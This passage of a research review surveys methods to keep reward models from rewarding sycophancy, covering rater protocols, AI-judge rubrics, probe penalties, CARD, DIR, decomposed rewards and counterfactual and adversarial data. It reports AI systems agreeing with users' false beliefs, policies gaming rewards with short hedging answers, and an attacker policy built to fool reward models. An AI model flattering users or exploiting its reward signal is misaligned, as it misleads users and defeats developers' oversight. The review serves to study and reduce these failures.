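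Developers can also look for bad labels after the raters have finished. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each training comparison affects a model's performance on a small trusted set. Comparisons that pull the model away from the trusted choices become candidates for relabelling. To test this on sycophancy, the researchers had language models score answers for sycophancy, then flipped labels in Anthropic's data to create a biased dataset. Planted errors like these are a clear target, but real raters' bias is fainter and mixed with good reasons for agreeing. The method also needs somebody to label the trusted set without the bias.

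### Asking a different question

Raters who are asked which answer they prefer may reward whatever made the conversation pleasant. In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

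People who picked the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their favourite gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. So the same three conversations might produce a different winner if the developer asked which advice was most useful or most objective. The study didn't train anything on the answers, so it shows only that people can tell these qualities apart.

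A protocol can build on that by collecting separate ratings for correctness and tone. A rater who knows the facts could then mark the answer about the oak as kind but false, whereas a single choice would combine the two judgments. The protocol with reference answers goes further by having annotators judge correctness first and consider politeness, fluency, length and formatting only to break ties.

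Separate questions don't help when a rater believes the saying, because the rater will mark the false answer as both kind and correct. A warm tone may also raise the score for correctness, even when raters score kindness and correctness separately. Scores for single answers also tend to be less consistent than choices between answers. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) randomly assigned crowdworkers to one format or the other. Workers who compared two answers agreed 57.3% of the time, against 44.2% for those who scored one answer at a time. Part of this difference may be due to chance, because two people match by luck more often when they have fewer labels to choose from.

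Developers also have to train the reward model on the extra ratings. Lambert describes how Anthropic, in its early work, asked raters for their preference on an eight-point scale and then reduced each preference to a win or loss for training. A developer who treated separate ratings that way would discard the extra information they had paid for.

### Hiding the user's opinion

A more drastic protocol hides the user's opinion from the rater. The developer would cut the user's message down to a question about whether the oak is a safe place to wait out a storm, and the rater would judge the two answers to that question. The developer would then attach the rater's judgment to the original message for training. This should help a rater who values truth but is drawn to the user's view, though not one who believes the saying.

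In practice, the answers tend to reveal the user's opinion. An answer that begins with "You're quite right" shows that the user gave an opinion, and usually what it was. The developer could delete such phrases, but the raters would then be judging text that the policy didn't produce.

Hiding the user's opinion can also lead raters to undervalue good corrections. An explanation of why the saying is wrong looks like a digression to a rater who doesn't know that the user believes it. An answer that just tells the user to go indoors fits the visible question better, but it doesn't correct the user's mistake.

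The losses are greater where agreement is warranted. If a user has said that they like poems to rhyme, a rater who never sees this may choose the unrhymed poem and teach the reward model to ignore the request. An automatic filter can also mistake a user's report of a symptom, an allergy or a measurement for an opinion and hide it from the rater, though a good answer must use that evidence. Strangers read emotions badly even when they can see the whole post, so removing context is unlikely to help with advice about a quarrel. The protocol suits factual claims whose truth doesn't depend on who is asking, and the developer would first have to separate those from everything else.

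### AI judges in place of people

Language models can judge answers without relying on a user's approval, and they can apply a long set of rules to every answer. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three AI judges with three human annotators on conversations about harmful topics. For non-violent crime, the human annotators disagreed among themselves about the user's intent in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, and the AI judges in 84. The gap was much smaller for harassment, at 43 and 38. AI judges also make it easier to change the rules, because a developer can give them the new text instead of retraining people.

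Consistent judges can still share a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta showed how this could happen by accident. Unlike most of the other experiments here, theirs had agreement with mistaken users as its main outcome.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues started from 3,602 values derived from a catalogue of values in real conversations between people and an AI assistant. They searched this list for values likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, and kept 20 distinct ones, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. All 20 sound like things a company might want in an assistant. They then asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each value, and didn't mention sycophancy in the request.

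Several rubrics rewarded agreement anyway. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validate the user's views and penalized answers that challenge them. The social harmony rubric included the instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." A judge following that rubric would have to prefer the answer that calls the oak safe.

For each value, the team also prepared a rubric that rewarded its conceptual opposite. They call the original rubrics emphasised and the opposite ones suppressed. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately under each of the 40 rubrics, using prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. They then compared the results with training under a neutral judge.

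The training algorithm, GRPO, has the policy write several answers to a prompt and compares their scores with each other:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation, the size of a preference hardly matters when the answers otherwise tie. If a judge gives four answers 6, 6, 6 and 7, the last one has an advantage of 1.73, the same as if the scores were 1, 1, 1 and 10. A judge with a slight bias toward validation can therefore change the policy as much as one with a strong bias, as long as the bias is consistent.

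After 1,000 training steps, the team tested each model on the SycoDrift messages, using a grader that was not given the training rubrics. Models trained under emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for those trained under suppressed rubrics. The rate was higher under the emphasised rubric for all 20 values, with the largest gap, 5.98 percentage points, for supportiveness. The average gap grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, and showed no sign of levelling off.

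The effect is nonetheless modest, and the design made it easier to find. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the 20 values because they expected them to cause problems. When they tried 20 values picked at random, some emphasised rubrics raised sycophancy and others lowered it. Comparing opposite rubrics also overstates the effect of adding a value to a neutral judge. The rate of inappropriate agreement was already 37.89% with the neutral judge, and the emphasised rubrics raised it by only about 2 points, while the suppressed ones lowered it by about 1.

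The suppressed rubrics aren't a fix either, because SycoDrift can't detect over-correction. The experiment covers one small model and one algorithm, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn against reading it as an estimate of how much sycophancy AI judges cause in deployed assistants. It does show one way a well-meant instruction can end up rewarding agreement.

An explicit rule against sycophancy may not keep the bias out of a reward model trained on AI labels. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward fitted to such labels still favoured sycophancy, although the judge's written principles discourage it. A developer who replaces people with AI judges should test the judges on mixed pairs, as they would human raters.

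### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned human raters to different protocols, trained a reward model on each set of choices, and compared how much the resulting models favour agreement. The closest experiments each lack part of this design. The vaccine study randomised the question format but measured only how often raters agreed with each other. *AIR* (2025) compares six prompts for AI annotators, which vary the number of answers shown, the detail of the guidelines and whether the annotator must explain its scores, but it focuses on general quality. Liang and colleagues followed two protocols through training, but used simulated raters and a shopping test.

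This is partly because preference data is expensive. Lambert says a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with the data delivered over roughly six weeks. Comparing protocols requires several such datasets. He also notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, so outsiders can't easily compare the protocols already in use.

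The first half of the experiment, collecting the judgments, would be much cheaper than the second, training the reward models. Detecting a drop in the agreeing answer's win rate from 60% to 52%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, takes about 600 independent judgments per protocol. A few thousand judgments on mixed pairs could therefore show whether independent, assisted or blinded raters choose differently from the people who wrote the prompts. Training the reward models would still be necessary, because a reward model can exaggerate its raters' bias.

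## Experiments that separate agreement from quality in the reward

A developer who can't change the raters' choices can use reward decomposition to try to keep the part of the learned reward that tracks quality and remove the part that rewards agreement. Suppose the false answer about the oak gets 1.405 for agreeing and the correction gets 1.0 for being true, so the false answer leads by 0.405. With the 1.405 removed, the correction leads by 1.0.

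The developer can't tell from the choices how the 0.405 splits, so they need other information about the bias, and the results depend heavily on how good that information is. It might be a set of labelled examples of sycophancy, a tag on every answer in the training data, or a second answer written without knowledge of the user's opinion.

### Subtracting an agreement score

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, looked for the information inside the reward model. They trained a linear probe to recognise sycophantic answers from the reward model's activations, then used its output as a penalty. In its simplest form, such a penalty gives

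r′ = r − λ(v·h)

where h is the list of activations for an answer, v is the direction that the probe has learned, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Choosing among N answers by the corrected reward produced less sycophantic answers than choosing by the original one. The developer has to supply labelled examples for the probe and pick λ.

This is very close to the deletion that Fein and colleagues tried, which subtracts (w·p)(p·h). If v and p point the same way, both methods subtract a multiple of the same quantity. Deletion removes exactly what the reward model was adding for the feature, while a penalty can remove less or more. In the oak example, deletion would take 1.405 from the agreeing answer. A penalty of 2 would put the correction ahead by 1.595, so agreeing would lower the score.

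Probe penalties resemble deletion, so they may fail in the same way. A probe penalty will also lower the score of warranted agreement unless the probe detects only agreement with false claims, and most of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested barely represented that distinction. When sycophancy falls under a probe penalty, the developer therefore also needs to check whether the model still agrees with users who are right.

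### Training the bias out of the representation

Deletion and probe penalties are both applied after the reward model has been trained. Another approach changes the training so that the reward model's activations contain no information about agreement and the score cannot depend on it.

Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed one such method, causal reward modelling, in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. It adds a penalty to the usual preference loss:

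loss = preference loss + λ·MMD

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how differently two groups are distributed. Here the groups are the activations for answers with the unwanted feature and the activations for answers without it. The penalty falls to zero when the two groups have the same distribution, because the feature then can't be detected from the activations.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, introduce a method called CARD that separates the feature before training the reward model. They assume that a prompt and answer arise from hidden factors, some of which depend on a tag S, such as whether the answer contains a flattering phrase. A variational autoencoder, which compresses a text into a list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the text, sorts those numbers into a part that depends on S (Z_S) and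 a part that doesn't (Z_C). It minimises

reconstruction error + β·KL + λ·HSIC(Z_C, S)

The KL term keeps the numbers close to a distribution that the autoencoder learns for each value of S. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures any dependence between Z_C and the tag, including non-linear dependence, and is zero when there is none. The developer then throws away Z_S and trains an ordinary reward model on Z_C.

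Ng and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this recovers all the information in the factors that don't depend on the tag. The tag needs only two values, but it must affect every factor that the developer wants to discard. They also prove a result for a version without a tag, which compares several raters and keeps only the factors that all of them respond to. This version works if every rater responds to every good quality and the raters share no bias. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that it can't tell a bias shared by everyone from a real quality. A general human taste for agreement would be such a bias, so this version is unlikely to help here. They tested only the version with a tag.

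The third method, DIR, comes from Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. Its objective is to maximise

I(choice; prompt and answers) − λ·I(choice; b)

where "choice" is the preference that the reward model predicts and b is a tag describing the unwanted feature in the pair, such as which answer is longer. I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so Li and colleagues use bounds. Minimising the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss takes care of the first quantity. For the second, they train a small classifier q to guess the tag from Δh, the difference between the two answers' activations, and penalise the reward model by

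average of ln q(bᵢ | Δhᵢ) − average of ln q(bⱼ | Δhᵢ)

The first average uses each pair of answers with its own tag, and the second uses each pair with tags from across the batch. If the classifier can only guess, the averages are equal and the penalty is 0. If the tags are evenly split, and the classifier is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, the penalty is about 0.88. Training alternates between the two networks. The classifier learns to predict the tag more accurately, and then the reward model learns to make the tag harder to predict from its activations while still predicting the raters' choices.

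### Removing a planted phrase

All three methods require knowing which answers have the unwanted feature. Ng and colleagues and Li and colleagues knew this because they created the feature themselves by adding the words "Yes, you are right." to some of the answers, as Wang and colleagues had done earlier.

Ng and colleagues used factual questions in which the user tentatively suggests an answer. The preferred answer was always the correct one. The researchers put a phrase agreeing with the user in front of some answers. When the user was right, they added it to the correct answer 80% of the time, and when the user was wrong, they added it to the incorrect answer 20% of the time. The phrase was therefore a fairly good sign of a correct answer in training. They then tested the reward models on data in which the phrase was progressively less reliable, until it mostly accompanied incorrect answers.

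In the hardest of these tests, the plain reward model was right 47% of the time, slightly less often than a model that assigned random scores (49%). Causal reward modelling reached 54%, even though Ng and colleagues had picked the penalty strength that suited it best. CARD reached 63%. Its accuracy stayed within five points of a reward model trained on the same data without the phrase, which implies that this model scored at most about 68% on the hardest test. CARD therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the phrase, but the reward model was small and poor at recognising correct answers even without the phrase.

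Li and colleagues used a much stronger reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and the public preference dataset HelpSteer3. They put the phrase into 20%, 40% or 80% of the comparisons and varied how often it appeared in the better answer. They then tested each reward model on clean comparisons and on comparisons with the phrase added to the worse answer. The table gives accuracy when 80% of the training comparisons contained the phrase.

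| Phrase on the better answer in training | Plain model, clean test | Plain model, phrase on worse answer | DIR, clean test | DIR, phrase on worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 82.3% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 92.2% |
| 50% of the time | 86.3% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 90.3% |
| 70% of the time | 86.4% | 79.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

The bottom row is the closest to agreement bias because its training data favoured the phrase. Adding the phrase to the worse answer lowered the plain reward model's test score by 6.7 points and DIR's by only 1.0. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the reward model's activations without using information about any particular bias, scored 84.0% on the same test, so most of the improvement over the plain model didn't require a tag.

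In the middle row, though, DIR's accuracy rose by 4.1 points when the phrase appeared on the worse answer, even though the phrase had carried no information about quality in training. A reward model that ignored the phrase would do equally well on both tests, so this one is probably taking points off for it. Li and colleagues give no margins of error, so some of the rise may be noise. But their test never puts the phrase on the better answer, so a penalty on agreement would count as a success.

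The same researchers also tested DIR on formatting, where they planted a bias, and on length, where they did not. After they added a small number of false labels favouring bold text, the plain reward model preferred the bold version of an answer 89.0% of the time. DIR reduced this to 51.2%, close to the ideal of 50%. For length, DIR reduced the correlation with score only from 0.53 to 0.47. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers are sometimes better. Agreement poses the same difficulty, because answers that agree with the user are sometimes better too.

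### Building the reward from named parts

A developer can also name the parts of the reward in advance and measure each one. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, using hand-written formulas instead of a learned reward model. Their results therefore show how splitting up the reward can change a policy, but not whether it can repair a reward model that has learned from biased choices.

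Mohsin and colleagues had a language model write two opposing opinions on each of 800 questions, along with a passage of evidence for each side. To provide baselines, a model answered each question twice, once with each passage, with no user opinion in the prompt. The researchers then added a user who asserted the first opinion, speaking as a student, an experienced professional or a Nobel laureate. The evidence supported the user in half of these prompts and contradicted the user in the rest.

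To score an answer, they used a natural language inference model, which estimates how likely it is that one text entails or contradicts another. If y is the new answer and b is the baseline for the same evidence, the parts of the reward are:

- pressure resistance: 1 − contradicts(b, y)
- context fidelity: entails(b, y)
- position consistency: entails(b, y) − contradicts(b, y), counted only when the evidence goes against the user
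- generic agreement: entails(user's opinion, y), plus 1 if the answer hedges
- factual correctness: entails(b, y), counted only in mathematics and physics

The reward is a weighted sum of these parts, with generic agreement subtracted. If the evidence shows that lightning often strikes the same tree twice, and a self-described meteorologist insists that the oak is safe, an answer that agrees will contradict the baseline and lose points on several parts.

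Two parts of the reward, factual correctness and context fidelity, have the same formula, so including both just gives that formula more weight on factual questions. Both use a model's own answer without pressure as the baseline, rather than a known right answer. If that baseline answer is wrong, the reward encourages the policy to stay wrong. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge this by describing the baseline as an anchor rather than a label for truth. The penalty on generic agreement also applies when the evidence supports the user. The other parts reward the policy for agreeing in that case, so whether the total reward favors warranted agreement depends on the weights.

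They first trained each policy to imitate baseline answers, then trained it with GRPO, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used in their rubric experiment. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with the full reward and with one part removed at a time.

| Reward | Shift under pressure (lower is better) | Match with baseline (higher is better) | Response to opposite evidence (higher is better) | Generic agreement (lower is better) |
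|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.031 | 0.182 | 0.421 | 0.000 |
| Without pressure resistance | 0.155 | 0.175 | 0.408 | 0.007 |
| Without context fidelity | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.413 | 0.000 |
| Without position consistency | 0.037 | 0.171 | 0.243 | 0.000 |
| Without generic agreement | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.419 | 0.287 |
| Without factual correctness | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.417 | 0.000 |

Removing a part of the reward mostly harms the corresponding measure, and Mohsin and colleagues take this as evidence that the parts control separate behaviours. But the measures use the same inference model as the reward and almost the same formulas. A policy should do well on a formula it was trained on, so the table provides little evidence about whether a person would notice the difference.

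Other figures for this model should be read with caution. On factual questions, its shift under pressure was already low before training (0.030) and didn't improve. On opinion questions, it fell from 0.068 to 0.031. However, each of the four results after training is identical for factual and opinion questions to four decimal places, which suggests a pooled figure or a mistake. An appendix also defines the match with the baseline differently, so that a higher value means the evidence affects the model's answers less.

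The best evidence comes from tests that don't use these formulas. Sharma and colleagues' test suite includes questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer, a kind of pressure missing from the training data. Llama 3.1 8B was sycophantic on 71.5% of these questions before training and still on 55.0% afterwards. Four other models improved by about the same amount. However, Mohsin and colleagues report no matching test in which the user suggests the right answer.

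The improvement didn't extend to every kind of pressure. When users mentioned how much effort they had put into an opinion, Llama's answers shifted slightly more after training than before. Mohsin and colleagues also report that emotional validation and indirect language decreased on ELEPHANT, while moral endorsement and acceptance of the user's framing did not. Resisting pressure from an authority, such as a Nobel laureate, is apparently a different skill from questioning a bad premise. A developer who decomposes the reward therefore has to specify each kind of sycophancy separately, and training may do little to reduce the kinds left out.

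### Comparing with an answer the user did not influence

*From Constitutions to Control* combines named parts with learned weights. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a long statement of how the assistant should behave, into 329 separately scored items. They kept 89 that varied enough to be useful in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. A language model scored candidate answers on each item. The same model then read the whole constitution and ranked the candidates, and the researchers fitted a weighted sum to its rankings:

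r = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + β₈₉φ₈₉

Each φ is the score on one item and each β is its weight. This resembles the regression that Sharma and colleagues used to analyse human choices, but here the fitted formula is used as the reward. A developer can see how much each item counts toward the reward and change one weight without collecting new choices.

When the procedure was repeated with three models, the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. All three had ranked answers under the same constitution, which discourages sycophancy, so the instruction alone didn't determine how they treated it. Gemma's preference for sycophancy appeared as a single weight with the wrong sign, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would have been spread over billions of parameters.

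The researchers first scored sycophancy by looking for signs such as praise. They replaced this method because praise may be deserved. In the new version, a grader rewrites the user's message to remove any hint of what the user wants to hear, gets a fresh answer from the same assistant, and compares the two answers. The grader then scores how far, if at all, the original answer moved toward the user's wishes on a scale from 0 to 4, ignoring differences in warmth, wording and length.

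Suppose a user says that an oak is a safe shelter from lightning and the assistant agrees, but it says no when asked neutrally whether the oak is safe. Its verdict moved toward the user's view, so the agreement counts as sycophantic. Suppose another user says that lightning can strike twice, and the assistant gives that answer whether or not it knows the user's view. It then receives no penalty, however warmly it agrees. This comparison avoids penalizing warranted agreement, and nobody needs to know the facts about lightning to make it.

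The comparison detects only deference, so it can't catch an assistant that believes the saying itself and calls the oak safe in both answers. It can also mistake learning for deference. If the assistant doesn't know an answer and accepts the user's correct suggestion, its answer moves toward the user's view. The grader is supposed to keep relevant evidence when it rewrites the message, but it removes opinions given without evidence, which may include a correct hint.

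To correct the reward, the researchers subtracted a penalty:

r′ = r − β·σ·(movement toward the user + movement away from the user)

σ is the standard deviation of the original reward across the candidates, so β measures the penalty in units of σ. Penalising movement away from the user's view keeps the policy from learning to contradict people just to appear independent. Mohsin and colleagues' reward also discourages this, because an answer that rejects the user's view when the evidence supports it will contradict the baseline.

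The researchers tested the penalty on poems, mathematical solutions and arguments. Each model rated the same text from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. For training, the researchers generated one candidate for each rating, picked the candidate with the highest corrected reward and trained the model to imitate it. A stronger penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models, including on arguments, which the researchers had left out of training. At the stronger settings, the difference was smaller than in any of the existing comparison models, though it didn't disappear.

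They also fitted a version in which the weights on undesirable items could not be positive, and got similar results. This constraint would have prevented Gemma's positive weight even if no one had noticed it. But it allows a weight of zero, which only removes the reward for sycophancy. A developer must still add a penalty to discourage sycophancy that the policy already has.

A separate experiment suggests that building a reward from named parts can also limit how much bias the policy learns. The researchers changed hiring preferences to favour gender stereotypes and trained both ordinary and rubric-based reward models on them. The ordinary models passed the bias on to the policy, while the rubric-based ones passed on little of it. The rubric records whether a person's gender changed the recommendation, but not which gender benefited, so the reward could hardly learn the stereotype. In principle,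 a developer could limit agreement bias in the same way, by leaving out any item that records whether an answer agrees with the user. Warmth or a lack of criticism might then stand in for agreement, and nobody has tested this approach on sycophancy.

### When the policy finds the gaps

A detector that works on existing answers may stop working once a policy is rewarded for evading it, as in the earlier example about where to put the picnic blanket. Mohsin and colleagues describe how they designed their reward to prevent this. Pressure resistance and context fidelity alone would have left room for vague answers that neither entail nor contradict the baseline, so they added position consistency. Hedged, agreeable answers could still get a moderate score, so they also penalized generic agreement.

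An early training run by Mohsin and colleagues collapsed into very short, hedging answers that averaged under 60 tokens. They gave zero reward to any answer under 60 words and held the policy closer to its starting point. They could fix this because short answers are easy to spot. An answer that reassures the user through its choice of examples would be much harder to detect with an inference model that compares the literal meaning of two texts.

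The penalty in *From Constitutions to Control* has a milder form of the same problem. Choosing the candidate with the best score also favours candidates whose sycophancy the grader has underestimated. The researchers think this explains part of the remaining difference in ratings, and that averaging several gradings would help. Their policies were trained only to imitate winners from a fixed set of candidates, so training did not search for new answers that the grader would misjudge. Reinforcement learning would allow that search, and the researchers leave open how well the reward would hold up.

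DIR could leave information about the tag inside the reward model, because its training makes the tag hard for one small classifier to find, but another classifier might still find it. The bound on mutual information is reliable only if the small classifier is nearly as good as possible. A developer could check by training a larger classifier on the finished reward model's activations. If that classifier recovers the tag, the score could still depend on it. Even removing the information completely could lead to bias substitution, where the policy exploits some other bias instead.

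### Why planted agreement comes out more easily

Linear deletion failed on natural agreement, while CARD and DIR largely removed the effects of a planted phrase. One likely reason is that the phrase, "Yes, you are right.", is a fixed string that can be removed without changing the rest of the answer. Natural agreement depends on how the answer's claims relate to the user's, so a reward model can detect it only from the meaning of both. An answer can endorse the saying about lightning, for example, without using any particular phrase.

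When users are usually right, natural agreement is also evidence of truth. Suppose users are right 80% of the time, half of the answers agree with them and half disagree, and a perfect reward model gives 1 to every true answer and 0 to every false one. The agreeing answers then average 0.8 and the disagreeing ones 0.2. The scores correlate strongly with agreement even though the reward model has no agreement bias. A penalty for any dependence on agreement would force the two averages together and make the reward model worse at recognising truth.

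A better requirement would be that answers of equal quality get the same score whether or not they agree with the user. Agreement shouldn't change the score of a true answer or of a false one. But to enforce this, the developer has to know which training answers are true. That's possible for factual questions with an answer key, but the developer has less need of human raters for those questions.

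Even the data that Ng and colleagues built contain a version of this conflict. If the user is right in half of the training prompts, answers with the phrase are correct 80% of the time and answers without it 40% of the time. A representation that is fully independent of the phrase must therefore lose some information about correctness. The tests then made the phrase less reliable, so ignoring it helped. Real users don't become wrong most of the time after training, and a reward model that ignores their views loses a useful clue.

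This may also explain why the penalty in *From Constitutions to Control* worked on a bias that nobody had planted. A user's remark that they like a poem is weak evidence of the poem's quality, so a reward model can ignore it and lose almost no accuracy. In the questions that Fein and colleagues used, however, a hint from the user could supply an answer that the reward model lacked.

The methods may account for some of the difference. Deletion removes a single direction from a finished reward model, whereas DIR retrains the whole network and can act on more complicated patterns. If a reward model can learn to distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement, it is more likely to learn this during training than from an edit afterward.

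The gap may instead come mostly from the tests. The damage from deletion showed up mainly because Fein and colleagues tested right hints separately from wrong ones. The published results for CARD and DIR don't separate right users from wrong ones in this way, so the same damage could be hidden there.

To distinguish these explanations, researchers could apply deletion and DIR to the same reward model, first with a planted phrase and then with natural agreement, and test each version on right and wrong hints. If both methods remove the phrase cleanly but make the model do worse on right hints when applied to natural agreement, the obstacle is the bias itself. If DIR preserves performance on right hints where deletion doesn't, the method matters, and training against agreement deserves more effort. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

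## Experiments with adversarial and counterfactual labels

A developer can also change the comparisons the reward model learns from without changing its design. Suppose 1,000 comparisons resemble the oak pair, and raters picked the agreeing answer in 600 of them. The developer could even the count by relabeling 100 of those 600 or by adding 200 new comparisons in which the correcting answer wins. To give the correcting answer a 90% win rate, the developer would have to relabel 500 comparisons or add 5,000.

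The choice of comparisons matters as much as their number. A reward model can fit a label for the wrong reason, so the developer needs comparisons that rule out the wrong reasons.

### One pair of answers, three users

The developer starts with two answers about the oak that don't mention the user. One calls the tree safe because lightning never strikes twice, and the other warns that lightning can hit it again. The developer pairs both answers with each of three user messages. The first user asserts that lightning never strikes twice, the second denies it, and the third only asks whether the oak is safe. The warning is true in all three cases, so the developer labels it the preferred answer each time.

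Suppose the reward model gives an answer *t* points for being true and *a* points for agreeing with the user, starting from the earlier values *t* = 1.0 and *a* = 1.405. The gradient of the training loss with respect to *t* and *a* scales with 1 − σ(lead), where the lead is the true answer's score minus the false answer's.

| User | Lead of the true answer | Strength of the push | Effect on a |
|---|---|---|---|
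| Asserts the saying | t − a = −0.405 | 0.60 | lowers it |
| Denies the saying | t + a = 2.405 | 0.08 | raises it |
| Gives no view | t = 1.0 | 0.27 | none |

All three comparisons raise t. The first lowers a by much more than the second raises it, so the reward for agreement shrinks. The two effects cancel only when a reaches zero.

The second user's comparison is easy to leave out because nothing goes wrong in that conversation, but it is needed when the reward model can't distinguish true answers about lightning from false ones. Given only the first user's comparison, such a model can fit the label only by lowering *a* below zero, and it will then penalise the true answer when the second user is right. With both comparisons, *a* settles at zero.

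When neither answer is better, the developer can label the pair a tie. A tie counts as half a win for each answer, so the loss is smallest when the reward model scores them equally. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, proposes training on ties to counter irrelevant features that models learn from comparisons. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) studies which ties to choose when the training budget is limited.

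*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes an easy way to make ties by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. If the question is about soup and both answers are about oaks, neither is useful, so an opening such as "You're quite right" should not raise an answer's score. This may not stop the reward model from scoring the same opening higher when the answer is relevant.

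### Adding flattery and taking it out

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used counterfactual pairs to measure biases in reward models and to reduce those biases through training. They studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy.

For sycophancy, the researchers generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language. Rewriting can also change other things, such as the text's polish, so GPT-4o rewrote the flattering version to remove the flattery, and the researchers compared the two rewrites to cancel out these side effects. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

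Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. Across the five features, the models preferred the version that exaggerated the feature in just over 60% of cases. Their choices differed from the human majority in 39.4% of cases, which the researchers call the miscalibration rate.

The average is misleading for sycophancy. People preferred the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models preferred it slightly less often. Three commercial language models acting as judges preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. So on this test, replacing a reward model with one of these judges would have increased the bias toward flattery.

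Even so, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. People and a reward model can prefer flattery about equally often and still disagree this much. If each prefers flattery in 50 of 100 pairs, but only 30 of those pairs are the same, they disagree on 40. Random choices would disagree with people on about 50, so these reward models were only a little better than chance at predicting when people would prefer flattery.

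To look for the source of the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one answer used a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4%. They then measured how well each feature predicted choices between the rewritten answers. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people, who slightly disliked the exaggerated features, and +0.36 for the reward models, which favoured them. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training can turn small imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences, though the sycophancy results show little sign of this.

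### What the augmented data changed

The attempt to correct the biases began with training comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature. GPT-4o added the feature to the losing answer, and the original winner was still labeled the winner. The reward models were then fine-tuned on 500 to 1,000 of these comparisons per feature (500 for sycophancy).

On average, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often reward models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on the original RewardBench test hardly changed. The table shows the changes by feature in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

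| Feature | Preference for the exaggerated version | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Sycophancy improved least. The reward models' disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, but both intervals for sycophancy include zero, so the augmentation may have had no effect on it. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to over-correction, because the reward models already preferred flattery less often than people did before the extra training.

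That explanation treats human choices as the standard, which is questionable because those choices may be biased. If people like flattery too much, a good reward model should prefer it less often than they do. The experiment can't show whether the lower preference was an improvement, because nobody established which users were right, and that would be hard to do for a question about modern art.

The training comparisons also resemble the design with only the first user. Flattery always appears in the losing answer, so the comparisons include no case in which the answer that agrees with the user should win. That answer had already lost before GPT-4o added the flattery, so a reward model that could rank the original two answers correctly would learn little from the new pair.

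Two newer methods examine the reward model to decide what to correct. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites answers without changing their meaning and gives more weight to comparisons whose scores shift the most. This raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, another test of reward models, by 8.7 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) finds biases, such as higher scores for polished or prestigious language, then builds training data to counter them. DynaCF's rewrites are unlikely to reveal whether a reward model favors agreement with false beliefs, because turning an endorsement into a correction changes the answer's meaning.

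### Searching for answers that fool the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues had to think of flattery before they could test for it. Adversarial training instead uses a second policy to search for answers that a reward model overrates. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built such a system at Nvidia and called it Adv-RM. They trained the attacking policy by reinforcement learning with this reward:

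attack reward = r₁ − λr₂, if r₁ is above the average score of ordinary answers

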